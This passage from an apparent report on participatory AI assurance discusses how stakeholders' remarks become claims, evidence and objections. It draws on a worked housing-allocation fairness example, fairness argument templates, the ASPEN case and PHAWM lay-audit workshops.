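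In one existing test, the decision-maker writes a single page explaining the system and its risks to a production-line operator with no background in assurance. The page passes if a non-specialist can answer basic questions correctly after reading it and an expert's spot check finds no misleading simplifications. At the hospital, the board member who approves the tool could write the page, and patients could be the non-specialists who test it.

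### Layers of detail and withheld evidence

Like the ICO, Burr and Leslie recommend a plain-language layer alongside more detailed ones, and they would show sensitive evidence only to those who need it. They also want independent auditors to develop the capacity to check what the public cannot see. They leave the details open, but the hospital could divide its case like this:

- **A one-page summary** describes what the tool does, the main claims, the known weaknesses and how to object.
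- **The full argument** gives every claim, warrant, assumption and objection in structured prose, with a diagram alongside.
- **The evidence file** contains test results, descriptions of the data and records of how the hospital chose its participants.

Each claim should keep the same number in all three layers, so that a reader can trace it down to its evidence. The summary must also state the claim's limits. If the hospital has tested the tool only on adults in the emergency department, it cannot call the tool "fair for our patients" in the summary. The panel can check that the summary is clear, and the panel's statistician can check that it matches the evidence.

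The hospital will have good reasons to keep some material private. Those reasons are a starting point for negotiation, and data protection law may require more secrecy in particular cases.

| Reason | What the hospital may withhold | What it should still publish | Who checks the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Instructions that would help someone tamper with the scores | Whether testers found weaknesses and whether the supplier fixed them | A security specialist whom the supplier did not choose |
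| Privacy | Patient records, and counts small enough to identify someone | Results for larger groups or longer periods | The panel's statistician, with lawful access to suitably protected data |
| Trade secrets | The model's code and internal settings | Its purpose, the kinds of data it uses, the fairness measure and the error rates | An auditor under a confidentiality agreement |

If the hospital has to keep something confidential, it should generally withhold evidence rather than reasons. An auditor can confirm a test result on the patients' behalf, but cannot decide for them which kind of error is more acceptable. If the supplier insists that the fairness measure is a trade secret, patients cannot judge whether the tool is fair in a sense they would accept. The hospital should then drop the fairness claim or find another supplier.

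Readers should also be able to see where evidence has been withheld. In its place, the hospital can publish a short note on what kind of evidence it is, why it is private, who has examined it, what they concluded and when the hospital will review the restriction. Such notes would also be useful in redacted reports on the most capable AI models.

The panel should help choose the auditor and write the questions. The auditor can publish the answer to a specific question, such as "Does the tool miss patients who need an interpreter more often than other patients?", without revealing any records. The panel learns very little from a general statement that the evidence is "satisfactory". The auditor must also be free to publish unfavourable answers, or patients will learn only of the checks that went well.

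Sometimes the hospital cannot see the evidence either, because the supplier holds it. Burr and Leslie suggest exploring contracts in which each organisation accepts legal responsibility for the claims in its part of the case and promises that it has not falsified evidence. This would give the hospital a remedy if the supplier lied, but an honest supplier could still have tested the wrong patients. The hospital should therefore also secure the auditor's access to the supplier's data before signing.

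Protecting patients' privacy can make it harder to warn people early about a fault. If only three deaf patients got worse in a month, publishing how many the tool missed might identify one of them. The hospital could publish a yearly figure instead, but a serious fault might then go unnoticed for months. The panel's statistician could check the monthly figures in confidence and ask for an urgent meeting if something looked wrong, without telling the panel who the patients were.

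## Turning what people say into claims, evidence and objections

Suppose a patient tells the panel, "I waited five hours and nobody checked on me." Readers of the hospital's assurance case will learn of this only if somebody connects the remark to a particular claim. That person has a lot of influence, because they can treat the remark as a complaint about one bad night or as a reason to doubt that the triage tool is safe.

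### From a remark to an entry in the case

The hospital can start by asking which part of the argument would have to change if the remark were true. These invented remarks show the main possibilities:

| Remark | Change to the case |
|---|---|
| Nurse: "On a busy night the alert disappears before I see it." | A new claim: alerts stay on the screen until a nurse responds. The hospital must now find evidence for it. |
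| Daughter: "Mum can't describe her pain in English, and the interpreters go home at ten." | A changed context: the case covers patients who need an interpreter only while one is on duty, until the hospital has tested the tool at night. |
| Patient: "I'd rather wait longer than have you miss someone who is dying." | Part of a warrant for a cautious alert threshold, if the group that chose the threshold shares this view. |
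| Patient: "I waited five hours and nobody checked on me." | Evidence against the claim that nurses recheck every waiting patient within an hour. |
| Porter: "You only tested it in summer. Winter is different." | An objection to relying on the test results all year round. |

One remark can change several parts of the case. The five-hour wait counts against the claim about rechecks and may also show that the hospital needs a new claim about how many nurses watch the waiting room.

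Professional writers of assurance cases are likely to reword what they hear in formal language, which can change its meaning. "Nobody listens to us" could become a claim that the hospital "communicates effectively with patients", which the hospital could then support by counting the leaflets it hands out. To prevent this, the hospital should keep the speaker's own words beside the formal entry and ask the speaker whether the entry matches what they meant. It should ask before anyone collects evidence, so that nobody spends time supporting the wrong claim.

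### Three kinds of objection

Objections can be rebutting, undercutting or undermining, and *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* gives an engineering example of each. A rebutting objection is a reason why the claim cannot be true. For example, a system is not safe if a hazard is present. An undercutting objection is a reason why the evidence, even if accepted, does not establish the claim. For example, successful tests do not show that a system works if they missed important conditions. An undermining objection is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, for example because engineers may not have selected their tests at random from normal use.

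According to *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, Kelly derived the first two kinds from Toulmin's work for use in reviewing assurance cases, and Goodenough and colleagues distinguished all three. The logician Prakken makes the same distinctions in *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, separating attacks on a conclusion, on an inference and on a premise. A premise can be an assumption or a piece of evidence, so on Prakken's account a patient who doubts that the test data resemble this hospital's patients is undermining the case.

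People need no training in logic to make remarks that fit these categories. The Alan Turing Institute's *Co-Designing Trustworthy Assurance* reports what people with experience of digital mental health tools said about those tools in workshops in 2022. The institute did not sort the remarks into these categories, and the claims below are added for illustration.

| What participants pointed out | Claim it would affect | Kind of objection |
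|---|---|---|
| An app usually works only if you accept all its terms. | Users choose which data they share. | Rebuts |
| People may stop using an app because they are deeply depressed, or because life is going well. | Usage figures show whether users are recovering. | Undercuts |
| A language tool may not cope with dialect, slang or cultural terms. | Tests show that the tool understands what users write. | Undermines, if the test messages left these out |

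The kind of objection determines what would answer it. To answer the first remark, a developer must either withdraw the claim or let users refuse some of the terms. To answer the third, it needs better test messages. The second requires a different measure of recovery, because ten times as many usage figures would be just as ambiguous. A team that misreads an undercutting objection can therefore spend months on testing without answering it.

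### When testimony counts as evidence

Burr and Leslie compare an assurance case to a legal case, in which one party gives reasons and another can question them. They borrow three tests that courts apply to evidence. A nurse might tell the panel that colleagues ignore the tool's alerts late at night.

- **Relevance.** The account must bear on a particular claim. This one bears on the claim that nurses act on alerts, but not on the claim that the scores are accurate.
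- **Materiality.** The account must be able to affect the outcome. If the hospital already accepts that nurses ignore night-time alerts and has stopped relying on them, the nurse's account is still relevant but no longer material.
- **Admissibility.** No other rule may exclude the account. Courts often exclude hearsay, for instance, and the hospital might exclude a story that identifies a patient without permission.

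Burr and Leslie offer no general rule for deciding which evidence to accept in an assurance case. They note that people accept anecdotes in conversation that a court would refuse. A hospital as strict as a court would lose useful information, because a charity worker could not pass on reports from migrants who were afraid to give their names. It would do better to demand less of testimony that raises a doubt than of testimony that supports a claim, since someone may die if the hospital accepts a mistaken reassurance, while a mistaken doubt takes only some staff time to investigate.

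The wording of the claim also matters. If the hospital claims that nurses recheck *every* waiting patient within an hour, one confirmed account of a five-hour wait refutes it. If it claims that they recheck 95 per cent of patients on time, the same account is a reason to examine the records but is little evidence about the rate. Favourable testimony from a small group is weaker evidence still. If a problem affects 22 per cent of patients, there is about a one in twenty chance that none of twelve randomly chosen patients experienced it.

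For some claims, testimony is the best evidence available. For example, only patients can say whether they understood the hospital's explanation or felt able to refuse, but the hospital still has to ask enough patients.

Burr and Leslie add that whether something counts as evidence depends partly on whether the person receiving it accepts it as a reason. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* (Burr, Arana and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar point from researchers at a 2023 workshop, that evidence that satisfies one stakeholder may not satisfy another. Taken too far, this idea would let a stubborn opponent reject any result and a trusting patient approve any tool. Burr and Leslie guard against this by requiring the parties to argue from values they share. The hospital could also ask the panel members to say, before a test, which results would change their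 minds.

### Why case writers look for support

A team normally begins an assurance case by writing its conclusion, that the system is safe, at the top of the diagram. It then looks for claims and evidence to put underneath. Nothing in this procedure makes the team look for signs that the system is dangerous, so it encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour whatever supports an existing belief.

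The official review of the Nimrod crash described an extreme case, in which many of those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. In passages that Burr and Leslie quote, the review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism. Confirmation bias can explain the complacency, but a better method of argument will not stop cynical people from being dishonest.

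Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that trying to show that a system is safe invites this bias. She wanted analysts to try to show that it was unsafe instead. Burr and colleagues quote the Assurance Case Working Group, which publishes the GSN standard, as accepting that the criticism may be justified, because a typical case argues for only one side. The group recommends that writers look for threats, seek disagreement and discuss evidence against their claims.

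In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) regard sceptical debate as the best defence and record the doubts in the case itself. Eliminative argumentation goes further towards Leveson's position. Its users list every reason they can find to doubt a claim and show why each one fails, so their confidence grows as they eliminate doubts rather than as they add support. The method still depends on the list, because users can eliminate only the doubts that someone has raised.

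Outsiders could help here because they do not share the team's assumptions or its pressure to launch on time, and they may know things the team does not, such as what happens in a waiting room at four in the morning. But someone who has campaigned against a tool may also notice only what supports their view, so a team should check objections as carefully as claims. Evidence that outside objections improve AI assurance cases is sparse. In Sweden, critics with their own staff strengthened the scrutiny of the copper canisters for nuclear waste, but they had years to do it and the subject was not AI.

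### An invented example: 200 housing places

In this invented example, a city has 200 emergency housing places and uses a model to choose among 1,000 applicants from two districts, A and B. Caseworkers interview all the applicants and find that 220 are in urgent need, so even a perfect model would leave 20 of those people without a place.

The city claims that the model is fair to both districts. Its evidence is that the model chooses 20 per cent of applicants in each district (the selection rate), and that 75 per cent of the people it chooses in each are in urgent need (the precision). Residents who take part in the assurance case ask instead what share of the people in urgent need get a place.

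| | A, at first | B, at first | A, after the change | B, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| In urgent need | 160 | 60 | 160 | 60 |
| Chosen | 160 | 40 | 140 | 60 |
| Chosen and in urgent need | 120 | 30 | 112 | 42 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 20% | 17.5% | 30% |
| Precision | 75% | 75% | 80% | 70% |
| Share of those in need who get a place | 75% | 50% | 70% | 70% |

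The residents accept the city's figures, but they deny that equal selection rates and equal precision make the model fair when it misses a quarter of the people in need in A and half of those in B. Their objection therefore undercuts the fairness claim.

The gap follows from arithmetic:

share of those in need who get a place = selection rate × precision ÷ share of applicants in need

In A, 20 per cent of applicants are in need, so the result is 0.20 × 0.75 ÷ 0.20 = 75 per cent. In B, 30 per cent are in need, so it is 0.20 × 0.75 ÷ 0.30 = 50 per cent. As long as need is more common in B, the city cannot make all three rates equal. Burr and colleagues point out that people still have to choose between fairness measures, even when they have software to compare them.

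Someone from A could reasonably defend the original rule, which gave applicants from both districts the same overall chance of a place. After discussion, most participants prefer to help an equal share of the people in urgent need in each district, and the city agrees. It moves 20 places from A to B. Eight of the people who lose places in A are in urgent need, as are twelve of those who gain places in B. Now 70 per cent of the people in urgent need in each district get a place, and their total number rises from 150 to 154. That gain doesn't by itself justify the change to the eight people in A who would otherwise have had somewhere to sleep.

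Residents of B then report that another 20 people are sleeping in their cars there. None has a place, and none appears in the city's records, because the application form requires an address. This objection undermines the data. If the residents are right, B has 80 people in urgent need and the model reaches 42 of them, or 52.5 per cent.

The city should check the number. If outreach workers can confirm only ten people, the share is 42 out of 70, or 60 per cent. The workers should also search A, since the form may leave out people there too. If 53 people in A were missing from the records, A's share would also fall to about 52.5 per cent, and the districts would be roughly equal again, but at a much lower level than the city had claimed.

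The city might reply that its claim covers only applicants, so the figure of 70 per cent is still correct. That would be true, but the city would then have to write "applicants" into the context, where readers could see that the claim leaves out people who cannot apply. Counting cannot settle whether the claim should include them.

| Step | Measurement or value choice | Entry in the case |
|---|---|---|
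| Decide what "urgent need" means | Value choice | Context, with the definition and who agreed to it |
| Count the people in need and the people chosen | Measurement | Evidence, with the date, the method and the caseworkers' error rate if known |
| Prefer an equal share of those in need to equal selection rates | Value choice | Warrant, with the alternatives, who chose and who disagreed |
| Estimate what moving 20 places would do | Measurement | Evidence for a revised claim |
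| Accept that eight people in need in A lose a place | Value choice | A stated cost of the revised claim, with the city's reasons |
| Count the people sleeping in cars | Measurement | An undermining objection, open until outreach workers have searched both districts |
| Decide whether people who cannot apply should count | Value choice | Context |

Keeping the two kinds of step apart prevents a statistician from presenting equal precision as the scientifically correct meaning of fairness, and residents from deciding by vote how many people sleep in cars. The separation isn't perfect, because measurements depend on earlier value choices. For example, if the city decides that a family sleeping on a relative's floor is in urgent need, every percentage in the last row of the first table changes.

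### The 2022 fairness template

The city could have started with an argument pattern, a reusable template of claims, instead of a blank page. Burr and Leslie expect such patterns to have more legitimacy if they are developed from the bottom up. Researchers could look for a structure that several existing cases share, or they could develop one with stakeholders through structured discussion. Researchers have few published cases to compare, so working with stakeholders is more practical for now.

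The Alan Turing Institute tried this in 2022 for digital mental health, a field that includes chatbots, self-help apps and software that advises psychiatrists. Regulators, policymakers, developers and researchers attended two workshops. The institute and the McPin Foundation, a mental health research charity, ran a separate workshop for people who had used such tools, who attended online or in person.

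In the professionals' second workshop, two groups each tried to build an assurance case for software that makes recommendations to a psychiatrist during a consultation, but neither finished. The Alan Turing Institute attributes this to the short time, the unfamiliar method and the difficulty of getting people with such different perspectives to agree on a goal. More training would help with the method but wouldn't settle the disagreement about the goal.

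One group worried that junior psychiatrists would defer to the software. They wanted to see mentoring by a senior colleague and a positive self-evaluation from the user as evidence that the developer had dealt with this. The self-evaluation is weak evidence, since a psychiatrist who relies too heavily on the software may not notice. In a survey afterwards, 13 of the 15 respondents agreed that the method would help to identify ethical risks, and none disagreed. One developer complained that the method was so open-ended that people would struggle to know what to include or to compare different manufacturers' cases.

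The people who had used the tools judged sample claims from a fictional development team instead of building a case themselves. They said whether each claim reassured or worried them and what evidence they would expect to see. The exercise is promising for a patient panel because it needs little preparation and produces objections tied to particular claims. But the institute combined the results with a broader discussion, so readers cannot see which claims failed to reassure people or what evidence they asked for.

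The researchers then produced templates for fairness and explainability. The Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance* explains the four arguments in the fairness template, and *Trustworthy Digital Mental Healthcare* (2022) gives the wording of the claims. They include the following:

- **Bias mitigation:** the team has identified relevant biases, and explains why it left any of them alone.
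- **Non-exclusion:** people can still use the non-digital services they need.
- **Non-discrimination:** the chosen statistical definition of fairness is the best overall for this setting.
- **Equitable impact:** the system improves mental health for the most vulnerable or disadvantaged people.

Under the third claim, the housing department would have had to defend equal selection rates before any resident objected. The template also has a place for describing the stakeholders, which traditional safety cases often lack. But a team could fill in every part and still not learn about the people sleeping in cars. The institute warns against using the template as a checklist and says teams need to involve stakeholders to complete it.

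Some of the templates' content can be traced to what the users said. They asked who paid for these tools and who stood to benefit, so the explainability template recommends a statement on funding and conflicts of interest. One participant said inclusion had to go beyond the characteristics protected by equality law and cover factors such as class and access to technology. The fairness template therefore recommends that teams consider disadvantages such as poor housing and unemployment.

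The Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* says that its team "co-developed" the fairness template after these events. The term fairly describes the themes, which users, McPin staff and researchers worked out together, but the institute does not describe users drafting or approving the claims. It also left the choice of evidence to developers and regulators, partly because suitable evidence varies so much between settings. As a result, the templates list the claims a developer should support but not the evidence that users said would convince them.

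### Later workshops and the York pattern

The institute's next project, on digital health more broadly, involved a narrower range of people. Burr and colleagues list three groups at its 2023 workshops: regulators and policymakers, practitioners such as software engineers and product managers, and academic researchers. The first group included the Care Quality Commission, NHS England and the Law Society. They do not list a patient group, although the project's report names affected individuals among its intended readers.

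These workshops are better evidence about the people who would write cases than about those who would challenge them. Practitioners said companies typically think about ethics only after someone identifies a specific risk or a harm occurs. Several researchers found it hard to write claims about fairness itself rather than about good management, such as who is accountable for the project. Patients might have found this easier, since the users in 2022 talked readily about who would lose out.

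Porter, Habli and colleagues at the University of York (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, contrast top-down design, in which experts specify the structure of the argument, with bottom-up design, in which directly affected people help create it. They call their pattern a hybrid. Experts provide a detailed template, and affected people are meant to help fill it in and check it for each system, which may lead to changes in the template.

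The York template is built on four principles: benefit people, do no unjustified harm, respect human autonomy and distribute benefits and risks fairly. Transparency supports all four. Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with an imaginary robo-taxi service, so the paper describes how affected people should take part but does not test this in practice.

A top-down template reduces the chance that a small group will forget a whole subject, such as privacy. It also gives engineers a reusable structure and lets them compare cases. But participants may spend their time filling in categories that someone else chose. Pedestrians might want to argue that the city needs buses more than robo-taxis, and a template that starts from a proposed taxi service has no obvious place for that argument. A hybrid process can avoid this problem only if participants can add and remove claims at the top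 of the argument as well as at the bottom.

Porter and colleagues set a high standard for the top claim. They consider a system ethically acceptable if no affected stakeholder could *reasonably* object to its use. In the housing example, the eight people in A who lose their places will object. The city would have to show that their objection is weaker than the one the twelve people in B would have under the old rule. If the city judges what is reasonable, it can dismiss any objection it finds inconvenient, so participants or an independent chair should have a part in that judgement.

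### Four parties and one case

The fullest record of people revising an assurance case together comes from ASPEN, a Japanese online service on which students practised programming. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* reports that the service's owner, a developer, an operator and a university instructor who used the service revised one case 40 times during a two-year project, and that it grew from 4 elements to 134. The owner also wrote the study, so it is not an independent evaluation.

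After a lecture of about an hour on Goal Structuring Notation, no participant had trouble reading the diagrams. This seems more encouraging than the 2022 workshops, but reading a diagram is easier than writing one, and the participants were programmers, engineers and academics. The project called objections "risks" instead of "rebuttals" to make people more willing to raise them. A patient panel could do the same, since many people would rather mention a risk than rebut an expert.

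The operator raised nine objections to the developer's claims. For example, the developer claimed that the service would never lose students' work, because it stored the work in a particular system. The operator pointed out that a disk could fail and that there were no backups. There was no time to redesign the storage, so the operator agreed to make regular backups. The developer and operator had competing interests, because the operator would have to deal with any weakness in the software, and the owner often had to mediate.

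The instructor found no weaknesses in the operator's claims. The study attributes this to the instructor's lack of technical knowledge. The instructor also trusted the operator's expertise. The parties revised the case ten times while reviewing the development claims but only twice while reviewing the operation claims.

The server crashed in the middle of a class. The operator suspected a software bug, and it took three weeks to find the real cause. The operator had claimed that the servers could expand to meet demand but had never tested this with real traffic, and nobody had objected. The top of the case also contained the mistaken assumption that 100 students would submit work from home, with at most five connected at once. About 40 students were using the service together in a classroom.

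The instructor may not have been able to assess the servers, but would have known how a class works. Asking the instructor whether all the students would log in at the same time might have exposed the false assumption before the first lesson. Although this is only one failure, it suggests that a hospital should ask patients and nurses about the assumptions and context first, and leave the technical evidence to people who can test it.

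After the crash, the operator asked the instructor to stop students logging in all at once. The instructor replied by asking for the extra servers that the operator had promised in the assurance case, and the operator eventually provided more capacity for classroom use. A written claim can give users something to insist on, even if they could not have spotted its weakness beforehand.

When nobody objected to a claim, the ASPEN project treated everyone as having approved it and as sharing some responsibility if it failed. That rule may suit professionals under contract, but it would be dangerous for affected people. A patient who says nothing may not have understood the claim, so the hospital should record "no objection received" instead of "patients agree".

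### Recording disagreement that remains

Discussion will not resolve every objection. ASPEN kept unresolved objections beside the claim as conflicts, each under the name of the person who raised it. Using names made the professionals accountable, but it could expose a tenant to a landlord or a migrant to the authorities. The public version should usually identify affected people only by role or group, and someone outside the project team can keep their names.

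Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, judge confidence in a case from four perspectives: whether its logic is sound, how probable its claims are, how well it survives challenge, and what risks remain. An unresolved factual objection belongs among the remaining risks. Its entry should state what evidence would settle the objection, who will collect that evidence and by when, and what restrictions apply until then.

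A disagreement about values needs a different kind of entry, because no further test will settle it. If eleven of fourteen residents prefer to help an equal share of the people in need, that does not make the fairness claim 79 per cent likely to be true. The city should record both positions, who made the decision and why, and let the minority write its own statement. In the invented housing case, the two entries might read:

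> **Objection 4.1** undermines the evidence. Residents of B report that 20 people in urgent need are missing from the records. This objection is open. Outreach workers will search both districts by 1 March, and until then the city will not claim that it reaches an equal share of people in need. **Objection 4.2** undercuts the claim. Three of fourteen participants hold that applicants in both districts should have the same chance of a place. This objection is recorded as a disagreement about values. The housing board chose to help an equal share of those in need because it considers need more important than district. The minority's statement is attached, and the board will reconsider if the number of places changes.

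The city should not mark the second objection "resolved". The board has decided, but the three participants still object, and a later board may find their reasons more convincing.

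## What people without technical training find, and where they need help

The residents in the housing example noticed that equal precision could hide unequal chances for people in need, but few real residents would come to a meeting with that comparison worked out. Researchers have begun to observe what people without AI expertise notice in participatory audits, where they carry out all or part of the examination of an AI system. Most of the evidence comes from short workshops, and it concerns audits in general, not assurance cases.

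### The PHAWM workshops

Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM) is a British project led by the University of Glasgow. For its study of health-related models, Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues held co-design workshops, in which participants help to design tools for people like themselves (*Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI*, 2026). The 17 participants included patient representatives, teachers and parents, according to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026).

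They examined two models. NHS Scotland uses the first, SPARRA, to predict which patients are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The second, the School Attachment Monitor, is a Glasgow prototype that analyses the speech of children aged five to nine to help psychologists and psychiatrists understand the children's bonds with their caregivers.

The participants identified possible impacts easily. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues report that some of these impacts do not appear in current taxonomies of AI risks and harms, and Fringi said that some did not seem to have occurred to the developers. Published taxonomies have to cover many kinds of system, so it is fairly easy to find impacts they omit. It would be harder to find impacts missing from a careful hazard analysis of SPARRA by its own team. The participants were also predicting impacts, some of which may never occur.

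Participants found it daunting to decide how to measure the impacts. They struggled on their own but responded well to step-by-step prompts and to examples of metrics that other people had used. Fringi concluded that they could give useful feedback on metrics with enough support. That is plausible, but responding well to help is weaker evidence than a specialist's check of their metrics.

The participants also wanted to change the audit. The researchers had focused on risks and harms, but participants wanted to record benefits too. They found "pass" and "fail" too restrictive and asked for a third option for impacts that fit neither. For example, a high SPARRA score might lead a doctor to visit a frail patient early but also upset the patient, who never asked for a prediction.

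The workshops were held to learn how to support auditors, and the University of Glasgow does not report that NHS Scotland changed SPARRA as a result. It is therefore unclear what an organisation would do with such findings.

### The audit method and the workbench

O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson, in *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, set out PHAWM's method as a branching diagram. The auditor first chooses between predictive AI, which might score a patient's risk, and generative AI, which produces text or images. The next branch depends on how much of the system the auditor can inspect. Each path leads to practical steps such as analysing outputs and completing a report. Readers can point at a technical term to see its definition.

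Auditors using this method look for "events" instead of harms. An event is something an AI application triggers that may affect someone and has metrics attached. Auditors can rate its likelihood, its size and whether it is good or bad. Participants can therefore include benefits, but a patient's sense of humiliation might not count as an event until somebody finds a metric for it, which is the task participants find hardest. O'Hara and colleagues say the framework is at an early stage and plan to test it in different fields.

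In February 2026 the project released a free, open-source workbench, which the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) describes in four stages:

1. The instigator, such as an organisation that owns or may buy the system, describes it in plain language.
2. The instigator invites users and people whom the system's decisions affect.
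3. Participants identify good and bad impacts, create metrics and set their own criteria. The system passes or fails on each participant's criteria.
4. The instigator collects the results and can use them to plan changes.

Participants have real control over the third stage, but the instigator controls the other three. If a hospital's description doesn't mention that it tested the triage tool only in summer, participants may never think to ask about winter, so an outsider should check the description before anyone relies on it. The hospital also needs to decide in advance how to treat a split result. Twelve patients could set twelve different thresholds, and a tool that meets seven and misses five has no obvious overall grade.

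An organisation can use the workbench on a product it has built or one it is considering. A hospital that audits a product before buying it can still choose another supplier. The project is also developing training and support for certification.

### What the search audit found and missed

In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to audit a search engine in three two-and-a-half-hour workshops. They recruited on a university campus and paid each participant £40. Participants did not need prior knowledge of AI, but many were postgraduate students and one was a software engineer, so they were not typical members of the public.

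The participants searched a copy of English-language Wikipedia with two ranking methods. One matched keywords, and the other used a neural network to reorder the first 100 keyword results by meaning. The researchers scored both methods on the query "famous doctor" using NDCG, a standard relevance measure that equals 1 when the results are in the best possible order. The keyword method scored 0.09 and the neural method scored 1.

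The neural ranking could not improve by that measure. Participants in one workshop wrote on a note about its results, "All dead? All men? Mostly, but not all European." Rezk and colleagues confirm that the biographies were mostly of European men. The relevance score was correct, but it measures only whether results match the query. An assurance case that cited the score as evidence of fairness would be open to an undercutting objection, and these participants found the grounds for one in a few minutes of searching.

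In another task, participants could filter results by details such as country and switch on an automatic fairness function. Many welcomed the extra information but wanted to know where the articles came from and how to report a problem. One said filtering was like "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

The last task went less well. The researchers had altered one biography so that it rose from 17th place into the top five results for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. They showed only those five results to make the altered biography easier to spot. Participants still accepted the list as genuine at first, and questioned the biography only after facilitators prompted them several times to look more closely.

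Rezk and colleagues attribute this to the trust participants had developed in the neural method during the earlier tasks. That fits what participants said afterwards, but the tasks came in the same order in every workshop, so tiredness may also have contributed. The choice of brand may have contributed too, since it is less familiar in Glasgow than in North America. Showing a second group the altered list first would help to separate these causes.

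Whatever the reason a panel doesn't mention tampering, a hospital should not treat the omission as evidence that nobody has tampered with its tool. The hospital needs a security specialist to try tampering with the tool. The search engine was also a research model built for the workshops, so the study could not show whether a company would have acted on the participants' criticisms.

### Local knowledge and the missing comparison

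Only people with the relevant background can see some errors. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT's answer to a question about Captain Cook's relationship with Hawai'i. The answer described an initial welcome, growing tensions and Cook's death in 1779. It left out his attempt to kidnap the island's ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. An auditor who checked each sentence for factual mistakes might have found none.

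Zhao and colleagues held four workshops with 22 public school educators on the island of O'ahu. The educators wanted tools that would flag problematic answers and show whether an answer reflected Western narratives or Native Hawaiian experience. They also wanted to trace the genealogy of a source, because the descent of knowledge is central to Hawaiian cultural practice. An ordinary list of references would not meet that need. The workshops produced designs for auditing tools but did not test whether the tools work. Zhao and colleagues caution that the specific findings may not apply elsewhere.

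WeAudit (2025) deals with a later problem, getting users' observations to the people who build the system. Its developers began by studying the needs of 11 end users and seven industry practitioners who had involved users in audits. Rezk and colleagues describe the resulting system as helping individual users to document harms in text-to-image AI and then produce reports for practitioners. Involving both groups was sensible, since a complaint that makes sense to users may not give an engineer what they need to reproduce the problem. Even with a usable report, a company can still choose not to fix the problem.

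None of this shows that lay participants find harms that a competent expert audit would miss. *Queering the Audits* (2026) reports a workshop in which 16 people examined four AI scenarios for harms to queer communities. The researchers present it as a proof of concept because they ran no technical audit of the same systems for comparison. The participants all had technical backgrounds in AI and came from one conference, and each group had only 30 minutes for its analysis. The workshop is therefore better evidence about professionals who draw on their own lives than about people who are new to AI.

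A fair comparison would give an expert team and a mixed team the same system and the same number of hours, because any additional auditor is likely to find something. Reviewers who did not know which team reported each harm would then check whether it was real. Such a trial would cost far more than a workshop, but a health service planning many participatory audits could reasonably fund one first.

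### From a complaint to a test

A complaint does not specify most of what a test requires. The note about famous doctors contains at least three complaints, about who is dead, who is male and who is European. Rezk and colleagues did not turn the note into a formal test, so the steps and numbers below are invented.

The participants choose one complaint and say whom it harms. They settle on the complaint that children who search for doctors see few women and may conclude that medicine is a man's job.

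The simplest metric is the share of women among the first ten results, but it counts every result equally, and children are more likely to read the first result than the tenth. A statistician suggests weighting each result by 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1), so the first counts 1, the second 0.63 and the tenth 0.29. If two of the ten results are women, the simple share is 20 per cent wherever they appear. The weighted share is 36 per cent if they come first and second, but 13 per cent if they come ninth and tenth. The participants prefer the weighted share because it fits the harm they described.

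Because one query cannot represent everything a child might type, participants collect 50 realistic searches, such as "first heart surgeon" and "doctors who changed history". The weighted share averages 15 per cent across these searches, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. If the searches are a fair sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 19 per cent. With only eight searches, it would have run from about 3 to 27 per cent.

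Two participants want different thresholds. Women are the subject of 18 per cent of the doctors' biographies in the collection, and one participant wants the results to match that share. The other wants women to receive half of the weighted share, because the collection reflects past discrimination.

For the test, the team finalizes the software, collection, searches and threshold before looking at any results. Two people then label the biographies independently, and a third settles disagreements.

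The search engine clearly fails against a threshold of 50 per cent, but the result is inconclusive against a threshold of 18 per cent, which lies within the confidence interval. A form that offers only "pass" and "fail" cannot record an inconclusive result, which is another reason for a third option. The remedy also depends on the threshold. An engineer can correct a ranking that pushes women below their share of the collection, but if the collection contains too few women, somebody has to write more biographies.

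Participants identified the harm, suggested realistic searches and gave arguments about the threshold. They would probably not have thought to use a logarithm or a confidence interval, and an error in either could reverse the result.

Two studies suggest that people can do more of this work when software handles the arithmetic. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) first asked participants what fairness meant to them in their own words. They then used a prototype to turn their ideas into criteria. Some used existing metrics, some combined them and some created new ones. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 lay participants assessed a credit-rating scenario. They chose different metrics for different features in the data and generally set strict thresholds, though the thresholds varied between participants.

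Some of those participants wanted a system to satisfy two fairness metrics at once. In the housing example, some pairs of metrics could not be satisfied together because need was more common in one district. Someone has to explain such conflicts before participants make both metrics a condition of their approval. Participants also changed their priorities as they learned more, so a vote in the first hour may record opinions they no longer hold by the third.

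People may also notice a problem without treating it as urgent. If the hospital asks its panel only for the three most important problems, it could miss a bias that everyone noticed but nobody ranked highly. *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) recommends overseeing public algorithms with audit tools that support both individual and group deliberation and help people reason about trade-offs.

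### Which questions need a specialist

For the hospital's triage tool, the technical questions could be divided like this:

| Role of participants | Questions | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Settle the question | Does the explanation make sense to us? Which of these harms would matter most to us? | They are the best authority on their own understanding and priorities. |
| Inform the answer | Which groups should the hospital test separately? How large a difference between groups is tolerable? Do the records match what happens on the ward? | They know part of the answer, but the law, other patients and other evidence also matter. |
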